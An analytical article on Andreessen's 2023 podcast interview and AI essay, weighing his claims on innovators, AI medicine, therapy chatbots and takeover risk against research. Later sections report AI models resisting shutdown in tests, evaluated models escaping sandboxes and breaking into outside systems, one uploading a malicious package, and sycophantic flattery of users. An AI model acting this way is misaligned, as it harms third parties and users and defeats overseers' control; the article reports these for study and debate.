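# Marc Andreessen on the Huberman Lab podcast (2023): innovators, AI and regulation

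## The interview and the essay behind it

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer and investor. He co-created Mosaic, one of the first widely used web browsers, and co-founded the browser company Netscape and later Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young technology companies. On 4 September 2023, Andrew Huberman, a professor of neurobiology and ophthalmology at Stanford School of Medicine, released an almost three-hour interview with him on Huberman Lab, a free podcast about science and its everyday uses. According to the timestamps in the transcript, Huberman Lab's *Marc Andreessen*, the two men talked for nearly an hour and a half about inventors, universities and public trust before they turned to AI. Much of what Andreessen then said about AI depends on that first half.

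The interview took place during a public argument about AI. The chatbot ChatGPT had shown a mass audience the abilities of large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce their own. Critics feared for creative work, jobs and humanity's survival. Andreessen thought the reaction was hysterical, and in June he told the technology writer Ben Thompson that it reminded him of "COVID hysteria", according to Fortune (2023). According to Andreessen, some critics wanted to ban AI development, and the most extreme would accept air strikes on data centres to enforce a ban.

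### The essay of June 2023

Andreessen had set out his case on 6 June in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay on a16z's website that ran to nearly 7,000 words (Fortune, 2023). It begins by arguing that smarter people do better in almost every part of life, from health to income to raising children, and that intelligence applied to science and industry lifted humanity out of subsistence farming. Andreessen argues that AI can improve all of these outcomes by adding to everyone's intelligence. Every child would have an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate" (quoted in Prakash, 2023), and scientists, political leaders and everyone else would have AI assistants (Fortune, 2023).

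That opening step has a gap, because the research Andreessen invokes compares more intelligent people with less intelligent ones and does not measure what happens when everyone gets the same AI tool. Some of the benefits he lists, such as occupational status, also depend partly on rank, so a society cannot give them to everyone at once. His promise needs evidence from people who use AI in each field.

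The rest of the essay takes up five fears, and Andreessen rejects four of them. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because a machine is not alive and wants nothing. The fear that AI will ruin society through hate speech and misinformation strikes him as a pretext for censorship. He grants that every country bans some content. But in his experience of social media, once a framework for restricting speech exists, governments and activists keep widening it, and he expects the same of what he calls "AI alignment". (Researchers more often use "alignment" for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers and users intend, and "misalignment" for a failure to do so.)

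On jobs, Andreessen relies on an old economic argument. People who expect machines to cause mass unemployment, he writes, commit the "lump of labor" fallacy: they assume that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. He argues that machines make production cheaper, prices fall, customers spend what they save on other things, and the new demand creates new jobs. Wages also rise, because workers with better tools produce more and employers compete for them. This argument refutes the assumption that the amount of work is fixed, but it is much weaker if AI can do everything people do, a case Andreessen raises himself. He replies that prices would collapse, demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire people and use AI to meet it; if AI then replaced those people too, the cycle would repeat. But each time, an employer who can give the new work to a cheaper machine has little reason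 to hire a person, unless machines are scarce or customers prefer a human.

His answer on inequality has a similar gap. He argues that the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to as many customers as possible, so AI will spread to everyone and its users will capture most of the value. He blames existing inequality on housing, education and health care, sectors that he says resist new technology with the government's help. His example of how technology spreads is the carmaker Tesla, which used the profits from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper models. He notes approvingly that this made Elon Musk the richest man in the world. A product can therefore reach the mass market while making its owner enormously rich, so broad access to AI would not settle the question of who owns it.

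Andreessen accepts the fifth fear, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, and proposes to counter it with existing criminal law and AI-powered defences. He then adds a danger he ranks above all the others, which is that China will achieve global dominance in AI. He says the Chinese government sees the technology as a means of controlling its population. In response, he wants the United States and its allies to push AI into their economies as fast as they can.

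He has money at stake in that outcome. Fortune noted when the essay appeared that AI is core to many of the startups he invests in, and he closes the essay by promising that he and his firm will back as many AI engineers as they can. Rules that favoured large established companies would hurt the startups that venture capitalists own shares in. In the a16z essay, Andreessen asks readers to discount the views of AI safety researchers because "They are paid to be doomers". The same discount applies to an investor who profits from AI's success. But he also writes that impugning people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits, and it is fair to treat his own arguments the same way.

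### A theory of innovators

Huberman opened by asking whether great innovators share an essential trait. Andreessen answered with the Big Five, psychologists' model of personality based on five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and other negative moods). He said innovators are very open to new ideas of every kind and conscientious enough to work on one thing for years, a combination he considers rare because the two traits conflict. They are also highly disagreeable, since most people's first reaction to a new idea is that it is dumb, and an agreeable person would listen and give up. They need high intelligence, and fairly low neuroticism to cope with the stress. His list did not include extraversion. He thinks people have these traits from birth, though choices, upbringing and surroundings determine what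 they do with them.

Research on entrepreneurs partly supports Andreessen's description. Psychologists who pooled earlier studies found that entrepreneurs were higher than managers in openness and conscientiousness, lower in agreeableness and neuroticism, and no different in extraversion. The differences all run in the direction he described, but each was small, whereas he was describing people who are, in his words, "99.99% disagreeable". All the traits together had a correlation of R = .37 with being an entrepreneur, which accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in who was an entrepreneur and who was a manager.

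The evidence for disagreeableness is even weaker for innovation than for company founding. *The Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Model and Innovation Behavior* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) pooled 91 papers covering 32,786 students and employees. People higher in openness, conscientiousness and extraversion reported more innovative behaviour, and Zhu and colleagues stress openness. Neuroticism had a weak negative link. Agreeableness correlated positively with innovative behaviour, whereas Andreessen describes innovators as disagreeable. The participants rated their own innovativeness, and few of them can have resembled Musk or Picasso, so the result is stronger evidence against the idea that disagreeableness helps people innovate in general than against the idea that exceptional innovators are disagreeable.

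A study of startups also complicates the picture. In *The impact of founder personalities on startup success*, McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2023) used software to infer founders' personalities from their Twitter posts, then compared these with the outcomes of 21,187 companies. Successful founders were more adventurous and less modest than employees, which fits Andreessen's portrait, since modesty is a component of agreeableness. But the founders fell into six types, including "operators", who stood out for orderliness and humility. Companies with three or more founders were also over twice as likely to succeed as those with one, where success meant going public, buying another company or being bought. Twitter posts are a rough guide to character, and failed companies are often missing from such databases, but these data offer little support for the idea of a solo genius with one fixed personality.

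Andreessen's evidence comes from decades of meeting founders, and his firm chooses which ones to back. He told Huberman that he asks founders increasingly detailed questions, as a homicide detective would, and that the best sign is when they get angry. An investor who selects people this way will end up backing stubborn, obsessive founders whether or not those traits cause success. Later he warned Huberman about survivorship bias, the error of judging only by the cases that lasted, though he was talking about stock markets.

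### Martyrs, wild ducks and elites

Andreessen moved from these traits to people who change the world and then destroy themselves through a financial scandal, a breakdown or a string of public outbursts. He called them "martyrs to civilizational progress". He argued that civilization advances only when somebody does what nobody has done before, and that the appetite for risk this requires often wrecks the rest of the person's life. "It's a package deal," he said. He did not excuse such people morally, but he wanted the public to see their downfall as a sacrifice.

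Huberman asked for examples of innovators who took risks only in their work. Andreessen named Johann Sebastian Bach, a family man with a sedate private life, and, with some reluctance, himself. He said he never uses debt in business, avoids extreme sports and has a placid home life. He concluded that recklessness outside work is "an independent variable". This is a large concession, because if it varies independently, people can be original without being self-destructive, and society doesn't have to accept scandals from gifted people to benefit from their work.

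Andreessen thought companies could protect difficult talent, and gave as an example IBM, where he had his first job. He recalled that it employed 440,000 people, nearly all of whom followed strict rules, even about dress, plus eight "wild ducks" who did not. A wild duck could invent products, pull colleagues off other projects and report directly to the chief executive. The one in Austin put his cowboy boots on the table in meetings with colleagues in blue suits. Andreessen believes that the system worked for about 50 years and that IBM declined once venture capital gave such people the money to leave and start their own firms. He is a venture capitalist himself, and he offered no evidence to separate this cause from the others behind IBM's troubles.

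Andreessen's theory also covers the people who run institutions. He defines an elite by "who can get who fired". He cited Gallup polls in which, as he remembered them, trust in most American institutions had fallen from 60 or 70 percent in the early 1970s to far lower levels. He argued that trust had fallen because the public had learned how bad its institutions were. His main example was universities. He said a new university needs accreditation before its students can get federal loans, and that existing universities control accreditation. He concluded that old institutions have to come down before better ones can replace them.

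When Huberman remarked that most people who hear about AI are afraid of it, Andreessen fitted AI into this scheme. He called the alarm "an elite-driven freakout" and said ordinary people neither knew nor cared. He later said the elites were motivated by status, because a new technology raises the status of people who master it and lowers that of people who mastered the old way. Those with positions to lose therefore resist what a handful of inventors create.

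Andreessen gave no polling on AI to support the claim about the public, and low trust in Congress or newspapers is weak evidence of what people think of chatbots. His theory also doesn't fit some of the critics. In the a16z essay he concedes that a few of the people most worried about AI are "actual innovators of the technology". They stand to gain status from it, so by his theory they should be on the side of AI. He accounts for them by suggesting that they exaggerate the danger to make their work seem more important, or that they have joined something like a cult. With those additions the theory can explain away any critic, and it no longer helps anyone find out whether a particular fear is justified.

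### How Andreessen explained AI

Huberman asked Andreessen to define AI for listeners who knew little about it. Andreessen began with a choice computing's pioneers faced in the 1930s and 1940s, whether to model the computer on calculating machines such as the cash register or on the human brain. Scientists published the first paper on neural networks, the brain-inspired approach, in 1943, but the industry chose the calculating-machine model because it was the practical option. As a result, he said, conventional computers are "hyperliteral". They carry out instructions one at a time, without judgement, and when something goes wrong the programmer is at fault.

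His example of where this fails was a self-driving car that detects something tumbling across the road. The car should drive straight through a plastic shopping bag, because swerving might cause a crash, but it must swerve to avoid a small child. A programmer could try to write rules that tell the two apart, but no list of rules covers every case, because children come in all sizes and clothes, and one may be wearing a Halloween mask that hides the face. A neural network learns the difference from examples. Engineers show it many images, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network until its answers improve.

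According to Andreessen, this approach began to work in the decade before the interview, first with images and then with handwriting and speech. He said there were three reasons but discussed only one, the growth of data. The usual account adds faster chips and better training methods. Developers of face recognition once had thousands or tens of thousands of photos to train on, and the internet gave them billions. He said ChatGPT works so well partly because it learned from "the entire internet of text", which earlier researchers did not have. His main point about scale is right, but he overstates the coverage, since developers select and filter what they collect. He also leaves out a later stage in which people rated the model's answers and OpenAI, its maker, trained it further on those ratings.

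Huberman asked how ChatGPT could know which words were really Andreessen's. Andreessen replied that the current version had learned from text up to September 2021, when people still wrote almost all online text, usually under their own names. Identifying a person's real words would get harder after that, because AI could now produce text in huge quantities. He thought it impossible to watermark such text reliably. He suggested that public figures register their genuine work under a cryptographic key, so that anyone could check a suspicious video against the register.

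His account of neural networks does not fit easily with the essay, where he calls AI "a computer program like any other". Both descriptions are true in one sense, since neural networks run on conventional computers. But the assurance that a computer does exactly what its programmer wrote applies only to the hyperliteral kind. Nobody writes the rule a neural network uses to tell a child from a bag, and its makers have to test it to find out what it has learned.

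### Huberman's part in the conversation

Huberman introduced Andreessen as one of the most successful innovators ever and promised listeners "an important and highly lucid view" of the future. He urged everyone to read Andreessen's Twitter thread on AI, which he had read several times himself. The line he quoted from it matches the essay almost word for word. Andreessen's investments came up only as a sign of how closely he must follow AI, and Huberman did not ask how they might affect Andreessen's judgement.

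Huberman questioned Andreessen more readily on subjects he knew. When Andreessen dismissed the universities, Huberman defended much of Stanford and observed that people who call degrees useless still boast when their children get into a famous college. On AI he mostly voiced his listeners' fears and did not challenge the answers. He imagined an earpiece that stimulated his brain until it was making his decisions for him, and Andreessen answered that people build machines and decide when to turn them off. He also imagined an AI coach that learned his bank details and took his money. Andreessen said that this was not going to happen and that he could explain why. He called such scenarios technologically ungrounded, added that mass job loss was something they "could talk about", and moved on to misuse. Huberman did not ask him to explain why the theft would not happen or to discuss job loss,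 and listeners who did not go on to read the thread heard Andreessen's conclusions without most of the reasoning. The two men agreed most easily about medicine, where Huberman himself gave the first example, an AI pathologist that searches 10,000 tissue slides for the one tiny tumour a tired human might miss.

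## AI as doctor, therapist and coach

Andreessen extended Huberman's idea of an AI pathologist to an AI that talks to patients. He said surgeons need emotional distance to operate well, and they keep that distance when they have to tell a patient that he or she will never walk again. A machine can be as sympathetic as the patient likes, at any hour. Andreessen imagined a medical companion that would help people complete physical therapy, stick to a diet or stay off drugs and alcohol. He also thought chatbots would suit cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep them depressed or anxious, and he said ChatGPT was already "quite good at it". He expected "much better health outcomes" from pairing both doctors and patients with AI.

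Huberman then described an AI coach that detects when he has slept badly and taps his wrist before he makes a poor decision at two in the afternoon. Andreessen replied that people were going to live this way and that "it's going to start with kids." They would grow up with one machine as their friend, therapist, mentor and teacher, or with perhaps six personas, which they could listen to arguing when they faced a hard decision. Over time the AI would learn about its user and choose when to speak. The only risk either man raised in this part of the conversation was Huberman's worry about a device that steers the brain.

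These predictions need different kinds of evidence, because an AI can diagnose well without making patients healthier, and people can enjoy talking to an AI companion that doesn't help them.

### The study he cited

Andreessen supported his claim about bedside manner with a study he did not name. His description fits *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), published in JAMA Internal Medicine four months before the interview. He remembered the main result correctly but got several details wrong.

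| | Andreessen's account | Ayers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Thousands | 195 |
| Chatbot | GPT-4 | ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 |
| Doctors' answers | Written for the study | Existing replies by volunteers on a Reddit forum |
| Judges | A panel of doctors | Licensed health professionals, all co-authors of the paper |
| Scoring | Factual accuracy and empathy | Overall quality and empathy, with no separate check of facts |

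Three evaluators read each question with both replies, in random order and without names. They picked the better reply and rated each one from 1 to 5 for quality and for empathy. They preferred the chatbot in 78.6 percent of the 585 evaluations. Its replies earned a rating of good or very good for quality 78.5 percent of the time, against 22.1 percent for the physicians' replies. The evaluators rated 45.1 percent of the chatbot's replies empathetic or very empathetic, nearly ten times the physicians' 4.6 percent.

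The mistake about the model works in Andreessen's favour, since the system that beat the doctors was older than he thought. The source of the doctors' answers is a bigger problem for him. The physicians were unpaid volunteers replying to people they had never examined, and their replies averaged 52 words against the chatbot's 211. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may have mistaken length for empathy. The preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4 percent against physicians' replies of above-median length, and to 62 percent against the longest quarter. Length therefore seems to account for part of the chatbot's lead, but not all.

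One example in the paper shows that the evaluators' preferences did not always match their quality ratings. A runner who had hit their head on a metal bar asked whether to see a doctor. The physician replied with only a list of warning signs and an instruction to rush to the emergency room if any appeared. The evaluators rated this reply higher for quality on average than the chatbot's, 4.67 against 4.33, but all three preferred the chatbot's reply.

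These ratings measure how a written answer reads to a professional. The researchers did not check whether patients understood the advice, acted on it or recovered, and the patients did not rate the replies. In a later paper, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, a large online sample of lay readers also rated the chatbot's replies as better and more empathic. But they gave higher empathy ratings to replies they believed a physician had written, whoever the real author was, and the highest to chatbot replies under a physician's name. Some of the comfort evidently comes from thinking that a person is there, and an AI companion that is open about being a machine would lose that part.

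Newer models have kept their lead over physicians on forum questions. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, physicians' replies on Reddit received significantly more negative ratings than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area except citing sources. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, however, tested an older ChatGPT on harder questions about complex drug treatments, which health professionals, mostly physicians, had sent to an advice service. ChatGPT gave factually wrong information three to eight times as often as physicians did. Such errors matter for Ayers and colleagues' proposal that chatbots draft replies for doctors to edit, because finding errors in a fluent draft can take longer than writing the answer.

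### Diagnosis in 2026

AI diagnosis has advanced much further since the interview. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a paper in Science on its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Microsoft's benchmark makes the participant decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis, and keeps a running estimate of the cost. Earlier tests usually gave a model the whole case at once. MAI-DxO coordinates existing language models. In the version Microsoft described in 2025, a model played a panel of doctors, one of whom challenged the leading diagnosis while another watched the budget. This is close to the arguing committee that Andreessen and Huberman had imagined, applied to medicine.

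According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of the benchmark's 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent. A cheaper version scored 81 percent on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems.

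The gap is large, but the doctors were tested under unusual conditions. They worked alone, whereas a generalist with a baffling patient would normally consult specialists. The cases came from a medical journal, which chooses them because they are hard and instructive, and each has an answer. A system that does very well on them might still send many people with minor complaints for needless tests. EconoTimes notes that the simulations did not establish how patients would fare. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians', but it has not given a start date.

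Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real emergency cases. They graded its diagnoses at three points, from the first assessment on arrival to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). The model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of cases and physicians in 55 percent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). This result is more persuasive than a benchmark score because real cases are messier than published ones. However, the hospital had already treated the patients, so the model's answers could not affect their care.

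Another Harvard study, by Rao and colleagues, scored language models on five parts of clinical reasoning. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors rely on that list early, when they know little and have to decide which dangerous possibilities to rule out.

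Andreessen predicted that people would work in partnership with AI, but adding a strong AI does not guarantee that a person will perform better. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Those physicians scored 76 percent and the others 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, yet the physicians who could use it gained almost nothing from it.

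Patients have the same difficulty. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave about 1,300 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models alone named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People using those models did so less than 35 percent of the time, no better than a control group using their usual methods. Users left out important details and often failed to pick the right suggestion from those the chatbot offered. Both experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and a system that asks its own questions, as MAI-DxO does, may get more information from patients. Until someone tests that, the evidence that AI can diagnose well alone is much stronger than the evidence that people can diagnose well with its help.

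### Therapy by chatbot

Therapy chatbots are older than ChatGPT, and the early ones mostly followed scripts. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of chatbots that deliver CBT. Depressive symptoms consistently fell in the short term, while the results for anxiety were mixed. In the first randomised trial, college students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks became less depressed than students who received only information. The difference was about 0.44 standard deviations, which is moderate by research convention. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

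The best evidence for Andreessen's prediction comes from Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College that composes its own replies. Heinz and colleagues tested it in 2025 on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest joined a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among users with depression, and anxiety symptoms fell by an average of 31 percent among those with anxiety. Depression improved by 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations more with Therabot than on the waiting list, roughly twice the advantage found for Woebot. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of generative AI in mental health, also describes the trial.

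Comparing a new treatment with a waiting list favors the treatment, because people on the list know they are getting nothing, while those being treated expect to improve and receive attention every day. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of having something to talk to. The Dartmouth team had also trained Therabot on conversations that experts helped write, and staff monitored its messages and stepped in when a participant seemed at risk or the chatbot answered inappropriately. ChatGPT, which Andreessen recommended for the same purpose, had neither that training nor staff watching each conversation.

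Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. The therapy chatbot used solution-focused therapy, which concentrates on a person's goals and strengths, rather than CBT. With about 60 people in each group, the pilot could detect only fairly large differences between the two chatbots. A trial that compared a chatbot with human therapists, enrolled enough patients and followed them for many months would better show whether a chatbot can take over therapists' work.

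### Companionship and loneliness

A lifelong AI companion, unlike a month of therapy, raises the question of what happens to a person's other relationships. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, reports on a four-week trial with 981 participants. The researchers varied whether people used ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in a more engaging one, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less with others. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence on the chatbot than open-ended ones.

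The finding about heavy use does not establish cause and effect. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) includes the missing control group. For three weeks, 183 people spent ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. Afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly in their social health or relationships. Participants with a stronger desire for connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who did so reported that it had a greater effect on how they interacted with family and friends. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) offers more favourable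 evidence. De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion app, and that the relief recurred over a week of daily use.

Small daily doses therefore look harmless and may bring some comfort. None of these trials tested anything like what Andreessen described, an AI that a child talks to from the start and keeps for life. Nobody could have run such a trial in the few years since ChatGPT appeared.

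### Flattery, dependence and the law

Andreessen anticipated an objection, saying the machine would not be "making up words to lie to you to make you feel good" because it would also help people with the things they could do to improve their situation. But developers usually train chatbots by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This leads to what researchers call sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and endorse what they already think.

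In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured sycophancy in 11 leading models. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who talked to a flattering model about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again. A company that follows its customers' preferences will therefore drift towards flattery unless it deliberately resists.

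The same problem affects the empathy ratings. The chatbot replies in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* were less directive than the physicians' replies and contained more validation and more praise for seeking help. This manner suits someone who is anxious about a harmless lump, but it is dangerous for someone who has a delusion or plans to stop taking medication. Andreessen promised a coach that would never judge its user, but a person trying to stay off alcohol sometimes needs to hear something unwelcome.

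In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. It said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. That October, it estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Even a rare failure to respond well would therefore reach many people in danger, though the figure does not mean that ChatGPT made them suicidal.

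Bereaved families have sued over such failures. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer became attached to one of them and killed himself. Garcia also sued Google, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's rules by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. But the company had also acknowledged that those safeguards can become less reliable in the long conversations that a constant companion is meant to provide.

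OpenAI introduced parental controls, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Andreessen had expected lifelong AI companionship to begin with that age group.

American states have taken different approaches. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists there may still use AI for administrative work, but a company that offers a chatbot as a therapist risks a fine of up to $10,000. The law makes no exception for chatbots that have done well in trials, so it could deny people in Illinois a product like Therabot while they can still confide in ChatGPT. California instead regulates companion chatbots. Since January 2026, it has required operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to make clear that the chatbot is not human where a user could be misled. Operators must also remind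 known minors at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

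## Whether AI could turn on people, and what to do about misuse

Huberman asked how listeners should cope with the almost endless harms they could imagine from AI. Andreessen answered that people have to separate "the real problems from the fake problems". He said the fake problems included an AI that wakes up and decides to kill everyone, Huberman's AI coach running off with his money, and mass job loss. He also included misinformation, hate speech and deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio of real people).

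He then said there were "two actual real concerns" but clearly named only one, bad people using AI to do bad things, before going straight on to defences against it. The other was probably China, which he discussed a few minutes later and which the a16z essay ranks as the greatest risk.

It is odd that Andreessen listed deepfakes among the fake problems. Half an hour earlier, according to the Huberman Lab transcript, he had said that enemies would "for sure" fabricate videos of Huberman and that public figures needed a registry to prove what was genuine. A harm that calls for a new public registry is a real problem by any ordinary standard, though he may have meant only that deepfakes will not ruin society.

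### The off switch

In the interview, Andreessen based his case against machine takeover on human control. He was replying to Huberman's idea of an earpiece that steers the brain. Huberman was thinking of the ultrasound that clinicians and researchers already use to stimulate the prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps people judge what a situation calls for. Huberman would welcome such help in a delicate situation, as long as he could interrupt it.

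Andreessen replied that people decide when their machines are on or off, and that the individual "should always be in charge of" such things. The second remark is a recommendation, but Huberman had asked what might actually happen. Huberman's imagined device changes the judgement a person would use to decide whether to switch it off, so its owner could have full control of the switch and never use it. An answer to that problem would have to involve design, such as a timer that stops the stimulation unless the user renews it.

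Two passages in the essay also weaken the argument. Andreessen predicts that AI will probably be "the control layer for everything in the world", and a society that runs its hospitals and power grids through AI cannot casually turn it off. He also compares AI to air and writes that only a world government monitoring every computer could stop its spread. If so, nobody can turn off AI as a whole, though each owner may be able to turn off their own machine.

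### The "category error"

Andreessen also argues in the essay that animals and people struggle to survive because billions of years of evolution prepared them for it, and that AI has no such history. He describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He concludes that AI has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive, and that it will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

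Christoph Janz of Point Nine, a venture capital firm that also invests in AI startups, replied within about a week in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*. He agreed with everything Andreessen wrote about the benefits of AI but thought the sentence about AI not being alive deserved a prize for the number of questionable assumptions it contained. He gave the well-known example of an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which converts all available matter, including people, into paperclips. It does this without hating anyone, because its makers asked for paperclips and forgot to ask for anything else.

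Andreessen and Janz are using two meanings of "want". In the everyday sense, wanting involves feelings, and perhaps only living things can do it. For safety, it matters more whether a system chooses actions because they lead to a certain result, and tries something else when the first attempt fails. A chess program does this without being alive. If its opponent blocks one route to checkmate, it looks for another. So Andreessen's premise that AI is not alive doesn't show that it lacks goals of this second kind, which could lead it to hurt people.

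His point about evolution is better. Nothing obvious in the training of a language model gives it hunger, fear or a rivalry with other species. But Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and other theorists have argued that a capable system doesn't need an evolved survival instinct, because almost any task is easier to finish if the system keeps running, gathers resources and stops people from changing its instructions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. How far real systems behave this way depends on how developers train them. In contrived tests, researchers have found that some models sometimes interfere with attempts to shut them down.

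The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected mainly to the premise about control. Futurist Gerd's *Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World"*, a collection of responses to the essay, quotes him calling the idea that you completely control any system you build "obviously false". Readers' comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site repeat two of his examples: the scientists who built Chernobyl did not want a meltdown, and virologists in Wuhan did not want to release a pandemic. The Wuhan example is weak, since nobody has established that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Chernobyl does show that people can lose control of a machine they built, but a reactor has no mind and can't plan ways to evade its operators, so it is better evidence for the risk of accidents than for the risk of an AI takeover.

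One of Andreessen's defenders on the same site made the best case for his side. The commenter wrote that being able to imagine a program that escapes human control is not evidence that anyone is close to building one, or even that anyone could. Governments don't regulate lasers in case somebody builds one that burns through the Earth's core. This demand for evidence is much harder to dismiss than the claim that a machine must be alive to be dangerous.

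Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster who has long worried about AI, debated Andreessen in Harris (2023), *Debating the Future of AI*, on topics including evolution and the alignment problem. In a 2016 TED talk, Harris had explained his worry by comparing people to ants. People bear ants no ill will, but they destroy a colony that is in the way of a building. To treat people like that, AI would not need malice, but it would need to be far more capable than they are, have the means to act on a large scale, and pursue something that conflicts with their interests. Someone who doubts the danger therefore has to argue that AI will lack one of these.

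### Evidence from 2026

Andreessen also objected that the fear is unscientific. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it and how anyone would know that danger was near. Researchers can't test human extinction directly, but they can test for steps toward it, such as whether a model ignores limits on its task or hides what it is doing. The same standard applies to Andreessen, who did not say what a machine would have to do to convince him that it had goals.

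Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepted part of the sceptics' case in November 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that he thought the models of the time were not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk. But he said the technology was changing quickly and pointed to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

Less than two years later, Anthropic found that a Claude model had reached the internet in three separate tests of hacking ability and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It disclosed this in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), nine days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In September Anthropic revealed a fourth case and published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.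 Anthropic explained that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. As is standard in such tests, the models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

Some of this fits Andreessen's view. People chose the task, left out the safeguards and made the connection by mistake, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they did. However, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The models broke into strangers' systems without being alive or hostile. Janz and Patel had described this kind of failure, though this case was on a far smaller scale than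 the paperclip story.

The incidents also show a practical weakness in the off switch. Anthropic could have stopped these models at any time, but it discovered the break-ins only when it later reviewed its records. Its automated search of 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth case, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.

The evaluation group METR, which has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, published a broader review in October 2026. It examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

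Andreessen's conclusion therefore holds for the models METR considered, but his reason for it, that machines cannot have goals, does not. If he were right about goals, the danger would stay low however capable machines became, whereas METR's reason for reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Andreessen also asked how anyone would know that danger was near. That question still has no reliable answer, and METR's doubts about detection make it more pressing.

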